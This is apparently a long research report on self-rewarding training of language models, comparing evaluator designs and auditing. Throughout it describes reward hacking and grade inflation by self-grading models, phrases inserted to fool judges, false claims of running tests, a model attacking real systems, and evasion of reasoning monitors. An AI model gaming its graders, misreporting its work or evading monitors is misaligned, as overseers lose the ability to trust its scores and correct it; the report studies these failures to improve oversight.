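The table lists evaluators from most to least separate. Developers train a reward model, in the second row, on human comparisons of answers so that it can score new answers.

| Source of the reward | What training changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks ground truth | The model only | Comparing a final number with an answer key |
| A separate judge with fixed weights | The model only | A frozen reward model |
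| A separate judge that developers keep updating | The model and the judge | A reward model refitted to the model's latest answers |
| The same weights in both roles | One set of weights that answers and judges | Asking the model whether its own answer is correct |
| The model's confidence, or its agreement with itself | One set of weights, with no explicit judgement | Rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often |

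Some methods fall between two rows. A developer can use a frozen copy of the model from the start of training as the judge, so the two start out identical and diverge as the model trains. In *EvoLM* (2026), a judge with fixed weights scores each answer against written criteria, but the generator of those criteria trains together with the model, so the criteria change during training.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods by how much human work they still need. Methods that need less of it generally have evaluators that are less separate from the model being trained. A program that compares answers with a key is the most separate evaluator, but someone has to supply a key for every problem. A reward based on the model's own confidence needs no labels. Developers give up separation largely to save human work.

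### The self-rewarding loop of 2024

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, describes the best-known system in which one model both writes answers and judges them. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model had drafted the judgements in those examples, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked answers as people had.

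Each round of the loop then had five steps:

1. A fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of five, using written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and dropped the prompt if the scores were equal.
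5. An algorithm called direct preference optimization adjusted the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The updated model began the next round.

The first round of training used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. GPT-4 judged the model after one round better than its predecessor on 55.5 percent of test prompts and worse on 11.7 percent. It judged the second-round model better than the first-round model on 47.7 percent and worse on 12.5 percent. On a public leaderboard, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 percent before the first round to 15.4 percent after it, 20.4 percent after the second and 23.0 percent after a third. The gains were shrinking, and Yuan and colleagues expected them to stop.

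The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent over two rounds, without being given new judging examples. Most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, from the original examples, which raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent.

The improvement in the answers is harder to measure because their average length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same trend. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking.

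Yang and colleagues survey several ways that later researchers extended the loop. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also compares its own judgements, so that training directly improves its judging. Another group applied self-scoring to the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Others dropped the written judgement and rewarded confidence or agreement instead. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a problem writer, a solver and a judge of the solutions together.

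### Why developers merge the roles

Human labels are expensive, and they become unreliable once a model's work is too difficult for the people checking it. Yuan and colleagues wanted feedback that wasn't limited by human ability.

Self-grading can also be used for tasks that are hard to check with a program. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of designing a bolt. An engineer can easily tell whether a bolt meets its specification, but would need a long time to write a program that checks every possible design.

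Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, measured a benefit of this kind. They wanted a model to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted common knowledge. Training on answer keys for other reading tasks raised the model's score on a test of this ability from 28.2 to 61.8 percent. When the reward also included the model's own judgment of whether the passage supported the answer, the score reached 70.4 percent, but average accuracy on the original reading tasks was lower, at 57.0 percent instead of 62.1.

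In another of their experiments, the model saw the correct answer during training and was rewarded only for matching the answer key. It learned to argue for whatever answer it saw, including random wrong ones at test time. Asking the evaluator "Is the answer correct?" had the same result. When the evaluator instead had to say whether the solution followed logically from the question, which a comparison of final answers can't show, the trained model got over 80 percent of the problems right despite the wrong hints.

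Developers also want the judge to keep up with the model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that training moves a model's answers away from the ones its judge learned from, so the judge must score unfamiliar material. In *J-Zero*, a version with a frozen judge kept pace until the solver reached the judge's level, after which the judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a similar advantage from updating the judge in two robot-arm tasks. Two rounds of training with a regularly refitted reward model raised success from 64 to 84 percent on one task and from 60 to 86 percent on the other, 8 to 12 percentage points more than with the same reward model kept fixed.

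These results support updating the judge, but they don't support merging it with the model, because both systems kept the judge's weights separate. Rentschler and Roberts compared a judge that used the model's current weights to one that used a frozen copy from the start of training, and found little difference in accuracy. The main evidence that sharing weights improves judging is the three-point gain in the 2024 loop.

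### When controlling the grade beats doing the task

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives a formal condition under which a model does best by ignoring its task. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. One action always produces a reward of 1 and is always available. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Repeating the manipulation forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. Doing the task once and then acting in the best possible way is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of manipulation is therefore at least:

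1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0

Self-grading fits this description if the model produces both an answer and a grade, and the grade is the reward. The model can always output a grade of 1, so the condition holds for any task that it can't do perfectly. The advantage is largest on hard tasks, where r is low. The proof identifies the best strategy, but training may not find it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces sometimes.

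To test whether training finds it, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the reward was the grade the model gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself using the same prompt, but the reward was the true score. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true score.

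On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 when the model's grade was its reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, though Mistral still got 75 percent of the sums right while inflating its grades. On the summary task, Llama largely stopped summarizing. Its reward approached 1 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on the true score.

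The figure of 0.55 may overstate the model's overconfidence. The true score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that gave such a summary 0.8 would look badly overconfident. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is more informative because both used the same scale, although part of it may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

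The experiment clearly demonstrates the danger in its most direct form, because the training algorithm adjusted the grade as well as the answer. But it compares a self-assigned grade only with the truth. Without a condition in which a separate but fallible judge supplied the reward, it can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the judge from the model and how much came from using ground truth.

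### Real gains, then persuasive mistakes

The 2024 loop was less exposed to inflated grades because it used grades only to rank answers to the same prompt, so adding a point to every grade would not have changed the rankings. But a model in such a loop can still gain reward by writing answers that look better to the evaluator than they are.

Rentschler and Roberts studied this with Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The model wrote a solution. The same model, with its current weights, was then given the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". The algorithm compared six solutions to each problem and made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

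When the model graded its own training, its accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching an otherwise identical model trained on the correct answers. The starting model could evidently recognise a correct solution far more often than it produced one.

Simonds and colleagues had similar success with a frozen copy of the model as judge. In their first task, a number puzzle called Countdown, the model combined given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution took only simple arithmetic. They tried four judging prompts. With the most explicit one, Qwen 2.5 7B improved by about 20 percent, as much as when a program checked its work. With the other three, the model eventually found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward no longer matched its true performance.

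The same model then wrote its own practice problems in integration, solved them and judged the results. It improved by 8 percent and reached 43 percent on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee before levelling off. GPT-4o scored 42 percent, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead means little. A simpler set of integrals gave a more useful result. The model improved even though the judge wrongly accepted about 10 percent of bad solutions and wrongly rejected about 10 percent of good ones.

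Training can evidently tolerate a fair amount of grading error if the errors have no pattern the model can exploit. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude from other studies that wrongly rejecting good answers mostly slows learning, while wrongly accepting a recognisable kind of bad answer can stop or reverse progress.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever someone proposes. A developer can avoid the collapse by stopping early, but needs some ground truth to know when, because the reward doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

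*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found no initial improvement. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and trained on the resulting preferences. Zhou measured true accuracy with a hidden answer key that played no part in that training. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 percent of its own answers, up from 72 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

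A short calculation shows how large this kind of gap can become. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting the true accuracy gives:

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

At 20 percent accuracy, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy started at about 84 percent and the gap was only 9 points. The limit on the gap offers the least protection when the model often fails and nobody has an answer key, which is also when developers most want self-grading.

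Rentschler and Roberts's model improved greatly while Zhou's did not improve at all, although the two studies used similar models and the same problems. Zhou made the model answer without written reasoning to hold its accuracy down. It could not easily produce more correct answers, so persuasion was the main way to gain reward. Rentschler and Roberts's model could reason in writing and had plenty of room to improve. The two results are consistent if training first exploits whichever route to reward is easier, and turns to persuasion once the gains from answering correctly run out. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

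Training the judge on its own verdicts can fail even more completely. Yang and colleagues found that the judge in their SPELL system could collapse when it learned only from the majority vote of its earlier verdicts. Its errors accumulated until it marked every answer as correct.

### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Some methods reward the model for certainty instead of having it judge its answers. To compute an agreement reward, the method samples many answers to a question, then gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. A confidence reward uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

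He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared these methods and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. Different settings changed when the fall came but did not prevent it, because such rewards only sharpen the preferences a model already has. If a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, training on agreement pushes the right answer towards 100 percent. If the percentages are reversed, the right answer disappears.

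He et al. still see a use for these rewards on small sets of problems, where training did not collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. They also tested self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and performance improved without later falling. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits the good results on Countdown.

The most developed theory in favour of self-reward describes the same sharpening. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-reward converges under certain conditions. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. In each round, training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If π_t(y) is the probability of answer y in round t, the exact solution is:

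π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round therefore raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the power is two, so a model that starts with 60 percent on one answer and 40 percent on another moves to 69 percent on the first answer, then 84, then 96, whether or not that answer is correct.

Real training works from a limited sample, so Fu and colleagues bound how often it falls short. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about:

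(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model initially gives its most likely answer. Only the last term contains κ₀, and that term shrinks by a constant factor each round. With c = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the factor is about 3.3, so a poor start soon has little effect. With only one round, however, no self-rewarding method can be relied on to succeed if κ₀ is about as large as n.

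The result depends on four conditions:

- The models that training can reach must include the exact solution to the objective.
- The probability of the favourite answer must never fall below c, on any prompt or in any round.
- The favourite must stay ahead of the runner-up by a margin of at least γ in log-probability.
- The penalty weight β must be no larger than roughly 1/√n.

The requirements on c and γ apply to every round, so the theorem assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain. The requirements are also hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives each word of a 500-word answer a probability of 99 percent, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.7 percent.

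More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the model will settle on its favourite answer, which may be wrong. A model whose favourite answer is wrong would converge on it just as reliably, so for such a model the theorem doesn't support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the process protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem also doesn't cover the written judgements of the 2024 loop, although the researchers cite that loop's results in its favour.

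### What a separate judge changes

Models also learn to exploit judges that share no weights with them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to an action, such as a command typed into a terminal. A judge model scored each prediction on five qualities. The model began repeating key terms from the judge's instructions and inserting praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The paper does not describe the judge as a copy of the model, so this is ordinary reward hacking of an outside judge. It resembles the empty assurances in Rentschler and Roberts's self-graded solutions.

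*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also used separate judges with fixed weights and no answer key, and found that the judges accepted more wrong answers while the model in training did not really improve. Within one model family, weaker judges tended to be hacked faster. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy peak and then decline under two frozen judges from other developers, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. Averaging the judgments of four models, including the one in training, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse.

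Zhou measured how far mistakes that fooled the model's own judge also fooled the other judges in the table, none of which had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| The model, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

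The increase was largest for the judge that supplied the reward, at about 25 percentage points, compared with 9 for Llama. A separate judge is therefore a somewhat better monitor, as long as training does not use its scores. But every judge became easier to fool, which fits the earlier evidence that models from different developers share many errors. Training directly against a panel of judges did not fix this either.

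When a separate judge does the grading, a model has to earn a high score through its answers, so the manipulation in Africa and Ting's proof is no longer automatically available. It becomes available again if the model finds a phrase or style that wins full marks on every question. A fixed judge also applies the same standard throughout training, which makes later checks easier, but developers lose the benefit of a judge that improves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that if developers update a separate judge using only the model's answers and no outside evidence, the model and judge can still end up relying on the same shortcuts.

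### Small amounts of ground truth

A small amount of outside evidence prevented the late collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. For a random share of the training problems, they showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the solution was correct. The model writing the solution never saw these answers. When the evaluator saw the answers to 10 percent of problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly.

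The researchers think that these examples anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The reward's logarithmic form may also help. Suppose that when the evaluator can't see the answer, a persuasive but wrong solution raises its probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 percent. The logarithm rises by about 0.1. If the evaluator can see the answer, it might give the same solution a probability of 0.1 percent and a correct one 99 percent, a difference of about 6.9 in the logarithm. One checked problem would outweigh about 70 unchecked ones. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has tested the explanation, but it suggests that checking 1 percent of problems might not be enough with a grade between 0 and 1, because a single penalty couldn't be so large.

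Other developers have used ground truth in similar ways. SPELL limits its judge's drift by checking updates against questions that a program can mark. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, programs checked some predictions, and the developers combined the judge's scores with these results in a nine-to-one ratio. They also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told it to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed. They report that these measures reduced the hacking, but not how much each one contributed.

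Zhou found a remedy that needs no answer key. When the judge had to work out and commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution, without making it commit first, left the figure at 72 percent. When Zhou used the stricter judge to supply the reward, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero throughout training. Evidently, even an evaluator with the same weights as the model does better when it forms its own understanding of the problem, which is part of IEEE's definition of technical independence.

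This method depends on the judge's ability. A judge that accepts only exact matches can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't accept more wrong answers than the number of problems it would get wrong. In Zhou's experiment that limit was 7 percent, because the judge could solve most of the problems that the model had failed when it answered without written reasoning. If both could reason equally well, the judge would fail many of the same problems and the limit would be much higher.

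Committing to an answer also works only where there is one answer to compare, and an essay or a bolt design can be good in many ways. Ground truth could still help on such tasks if checks on some tasks kept the grading accurate on others, but Rentschler and Roberts tested their 1 percent only on arithmetic problems with known answers.

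## What can no longer be audited when evaluator and model are one

Ground truth on a small share of problems may keep a self-graded model on course, but an auditor who wants to know why a particular answer was rewarded has to examine the evaluator. If the evaluator is a separate model, the developer can store it and hand it over. When the model grades itself, the evaluator changes at every training step, and the developer may have kept only a few versions.

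### What an auditor can do with a separate evaluator

The table compares a judge that has its own fixed weights with one that shares the current weights of the model in training.

| Auditor's use | Separate judge with fixed weights | Judge that shares the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze it | One standard applies throughout the run | Freezing it stops the training, or splits off a separate judge |
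| Record its version | One entry covers the run | Every update creates a new version |
| Inspect it | Its weights and instructions only judge | Its instructions are readable, but its weights also write the answers |
| Rerun it on old outputs | Possible at any time | Possible only for steps whose weights someone saved |
| Test it on planted errors | One test describes the judge at every step | Each test describes the judge at one step |
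| Compare it with the model | A disagreement points to a possible mistake | They tend to make the same mistakes, so they rarely disagree |

Using the same judge for every model makes it possible to compare models over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, regraded training episodes from every model since Opus 4.6. On a large group of coding tasks, cheating had earned a reward in 0.12 to 0.44 percent of the earlier models' episodes and in about 0.06 percent of Mythos 5.1's. If each model had judged its own episodes, the drop could have meant either less cheating or a more lenient judge. The comparison is still imperfect, because Opus 4.8 presumably graded its own training episodes too and shares a developer with all the other models.

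Testing a judge on planted errors shows how much it misses. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking. The monitor flagged about 90 percent of them often enough to count as a severe problem. One example it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

A fixed judge's error rate can also go out of date, because training changes the answers it sees. In Zhou's experiment, even judges that took no part in the training, such as Llama, accepted more wrong answers afterward. Their weights had not changed, so the answers must have become more persuasive. An auditor could not draw that conclusion if the judge trained alongside the model.

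Fixed evaluators also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic used older models to search its computer-use training tasks for loopholes, and those models missed tricks that more capable ones found. A later audit found that about half of these environments rewarded such tricks or left them available. Developers therefore have to replace their evaluators periodically, but they can keep the old ones.

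### A disputed score at step 10,000

Suppose a developer trains a coding model for 20,000 steps, and the finished model often claims to have run tests that it never ran. The training log contains an answer from step 10,000 that made this false claim and scored 0.95 out of 1. An auditor wants to know why that answer scored so high.

If the developer saved a separate judge and its instructions, the auditor can investigate directly:

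1. Score the logged answer again. A result close to 0.95 confirms that the log is accurate and that this is the right judge.
2. Delete the sentence about the tests and score the answer once more. If the score falls to 0.55, the false claim was worth 0.40.
3. Give the judge 100 other answers that contain the same false claim, and count how many it accepts.
4. Search the log for similar answers to estimate how much of the training they influenced.

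Anthropic used the method in step 2 to investigate security incidents in 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked systems on the real internet while writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, then ran the model again. The model still took offensive actions, so its stated belief could not fully explain what it had done. The researchers could run this test because they had kept both the transcript and the model.

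In a self-graded run, the model at step 10,000 also grades the answers from that step. If nobody saved those weights, the auditor has a logged score and a finished model that has gone through another 10,000 updates. The auditor could have the finished model regrade an old answer, but no new score would show what the earlier version responded to. The finished model could also try to explain the old score, but its explanation would be a guess about a different set of weights.

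The same gap affects the whole reward curve. Let R(i, j) be the average score that the evaluator from step i gives to answers from step j. A self-graded run records only R(t, t), in which both come from the same step. Suppose this average rises from 0.60 at step 1,000 to 0.90 at step 10,000. The rise has two parts:

R(10,000, 10,000) − R(1,000, 1,000) = [R(1,000, 10,000) − R(1,000, 1,000)] + [R(10,000, 10,000) − R(1,000, 10,000)]

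The first bracket is the improvement in the answers as measured by the old evaluator. The second is the change in the evaluator's scores for the same answers, which is zero if the evaluator is fixed. To separate them, the auditor must run the evaluator from step 1,000 on the answers from step 10,000. If the average score is 0.70, the change in the answers accounts for 0.10 of the rise, and the evaluator's higher scores for the same answers account for 0.20. Those higher scores may be justified if the evaluator learned to recognise correct answers that it used to reject, but the auditor can only determine this by checking the answers against ground truth.

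Saved weights therefore restore much of the ability to audit that is lost when a model grades itself, but they can't make the evaluator's errors independent of the model's. A separate evaluator isn't enough either if its weights aren't saved. If a developer rents its judge from another company and that company retires the judge, the auditor can't rerun it.

### Why a reward stops being an independent test

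A score that is accurate on average can still overrate the answers selected for scoring highly. An answer's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the evaluator's error. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, answers that score 10 points above average are, on average, 5 points better and 5 points overrated. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so it increases both quality and error, and the score can't show how much each has increased.

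A second test, T = Q + F, has its own error F. If F is unrelated to E, the selected answers score 5 points above average on the second test, which matches their true advantage in Q. If F is as variable as E and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, they score 7.5 points above average. If the second test uses the same evaluator, they score the full 10. The problem is worse in real training, which selects thousands of times and can find new kinds of error.

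Developers therefore need held-out tests, whose results they never use to train the model. They can spoil such a test without training on it directly. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, which describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide training. If developers keep training until a snapshot passes, the released model is certain to pass, whether or not it is safe.

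Testing many snapshots can greatly increase the chance that an unsafe one passes. Suppose an unsafe snapshot has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Successive snapshots resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10 percent.

Anthropic described a safeguard against this in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. When staff find a problem, they build a simple test that recreates it and try remedies against that test, using training data from a different set of situations. They do not train on the outer layer of checks, which includes audits and monitoring of real use, or adjust remedies to satisfy it. The company accepts that these checks still influence training indirectly, because staff act on the results.

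This is a sound design, but outsiders have to trust that staff follow it. Even an uncontaminated test can also cover the wrong situations. The company reported that the most worrying early behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared in complex internal use, not in its evaluation suite.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, gives an auditor a second record besides the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But OpenAI's researchers worry that this advantage may not survive changes in training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore introduces tests to track it.

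If the reward depends on the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks good to the evaluator, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Developers try to prevent this by hiding the reasoning from the program that calculates the reward. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to that program in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and that the same error had affected two earlier models. The company did not know how much this had changed the model, but thought it might have affected its ability to keep secrets or reason in ways that people can't follow. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists further cases of reasoning being exposed to grading among the problems in the company's August 2026 report.

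If a model grades its own answers and writes a justification before each grade, and the algorithm rewards the whole output, training will favour justifications that lead to high grades. An auditor could no longer treat the justification as evidence of why the answer scored well. This follows from how the training works, but it is not a measured result.

Keeping rewards away from a model's written reasoning may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded about 25 percent of the time when the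 monitor could not see its reasoning and 16 to 17 percent of the time when the monitor could, but it wrote very little reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. When several indicators fail, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first went wrong. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may not do if it is weak or colludes with the model. Both problems are more of a concern when the monitor and the model share weights, because the monitor is then no more capable than the model and may treat the model's outputs as its own.

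Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users summaries instead of the original text, and that some of Anthropic's models leave it out by default. Without special access, an outside auditor may have only a summary to work from.

### Models that help evaluate themselves

A model can influence its own assessment by grading itself during training. Developers also use models to write, run, repair and grade safety tests. A model that helps with its own tests could affect the decision to release it, even if its grades never become rewards. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades to influence that decision, though their experiments did not test this.

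Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it. It judged the risk small because it considered its usual training unlikely to produce dangerous goals and had found no evidence of them.

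Part of this reasoning is circular, because the model had worked on some of the infrastructure that might have produced such evidence. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that the company acknowledged the problem without resolving it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model makes the less circular argument that the model was too unreliable on complex tasks to undermine the assessment. This argument weakens as models improve. By April, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic generally no longer relied on limits to the model's abilities, except limits to its reliability and its skill at acting covertly.

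The company separated the evaluator from the model more when it assessed Mythos 5.1. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model placed Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations drawn from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100. A judge model, the earlier Claude Mythos 5, then scored Mythos 5.1's behaviour on several dozen qualities. Claude Mythos 5 also shared the investigator's role with a variant of itself trained without the usual safeguards. The judge therefore had different weights from the model under test and did not change during the assessment. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts.

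The judge still came from the same family, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, argues that agreement among such evaluators may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic tests for one kind of bias by asking a model to grade the same bad transcript twice, once with Claude named as its author and once with another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10. Such a small bias would rarely change a verdict, but the test measures only the effect of the author's name, so it would not reveal a fault that the judge misses under both names.

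Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the assessment, with access to many internal discussions. The model called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but noted that it omitted some known gaps in the tests and described two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic published these criticisms with its reply, so readers learned things they would not otherwise have known. But the review was not independent, because Anthropic wrote the instructions and chose what the model could read, and because some of the scores in the draft were Mythos 5's own.

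Anthropic reports that outside evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught the security incidents involving Mythos 5 and a later case in which a model read files outside its test environment. These incidents are too few to show how often internal tests miss problems that outsiders find.

### What developers can keep cheaply

Developers can restore much of an auditor's work without giving up self-grading. The evidence for the available safeguards varies a great deal.

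| Safeguard | What it allows | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints | Rerunning the evaluator from an earlier step | Reasoning |
| Logged answers and scores | Searching and regrading past episodes | Examples from practice, with no measured effect |
| Fixed written rubrics | Tracing a verdict to a criterion | One small experiment |
| Sealed tests | Results that training has not influenced | Measured inflation of scores used as rewards; reasoning about sealing itself |
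| Outside regrading of a random sample | An upper limit on the share of inflated grades | Exact arithmetic; measured benefit only as part of the Gujarat reforms |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving it every 200 steps of a 20,000-step run would take 200 terabytes of storage, a small expense for a company that can train such a model. An auditor would then have a copy of the evaluator saved within 100 steps of any disputed score.

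Each log entry should include the question, the answer, the score, and the evaluator's instructions and exact version. The version matters because published descriptions of grading can be wrong. Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card that described a grading change staff had not yet made when they ran the published tests.

Logs also allow a search for earlier cases. After the security incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. Without an index of the records, outsiders can't tell whether a search was complete.

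A rubric is a written list of criteria for a judge to apply. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, refined one against tasks with known outcomes and then kept its wording unchanged. On customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3 to 11.5 percent. This is a reduction of a third, though the researchers describe it as roughly half as many. The whole difference came from three cases, so chance could easily explain it.

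The clearer benefit is that people can read and challenge the criteria. Quinn and colleagues also measured the effect of removing one criterion at a time, which is a better test of each criterion's influence than the judge's own explanation. They used the same model to do the tasks and to judge them, but its weights were fixed. When a model trains on its own grades, its interpretation of the rubric may change even if the wording stays the same.

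An outside body can write a test and keep it secret until training ends. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test in advance, to prove later that nobody altered it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have criteria that companies can't game, procedures that others can repeat, and conclusions that expire when the system changes.

The first two aims conflict, because others need to see a test in order to repeat it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of their datasets for testing written reasoning. Researchers can check their work, but the published questions might end up in a future model's training data. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some of the questions and keep the rest private.

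For outside regrading, an auditor draws a random sample from the log and checks the grades against ground truth or expert judgement. Suppose a share p of all grades is inflated. A random sample of n then contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the auditor finds no inflated grades in 300 random cases, the upper bound on the rate of inflated grades is 0.99 percent, provided the regrader is right. The next table also gives the bound for a regrader that detects only half of the inflated grades.

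| Random cases with no inflated grade found | Upper bound if the regrader catches all | Upper bound if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

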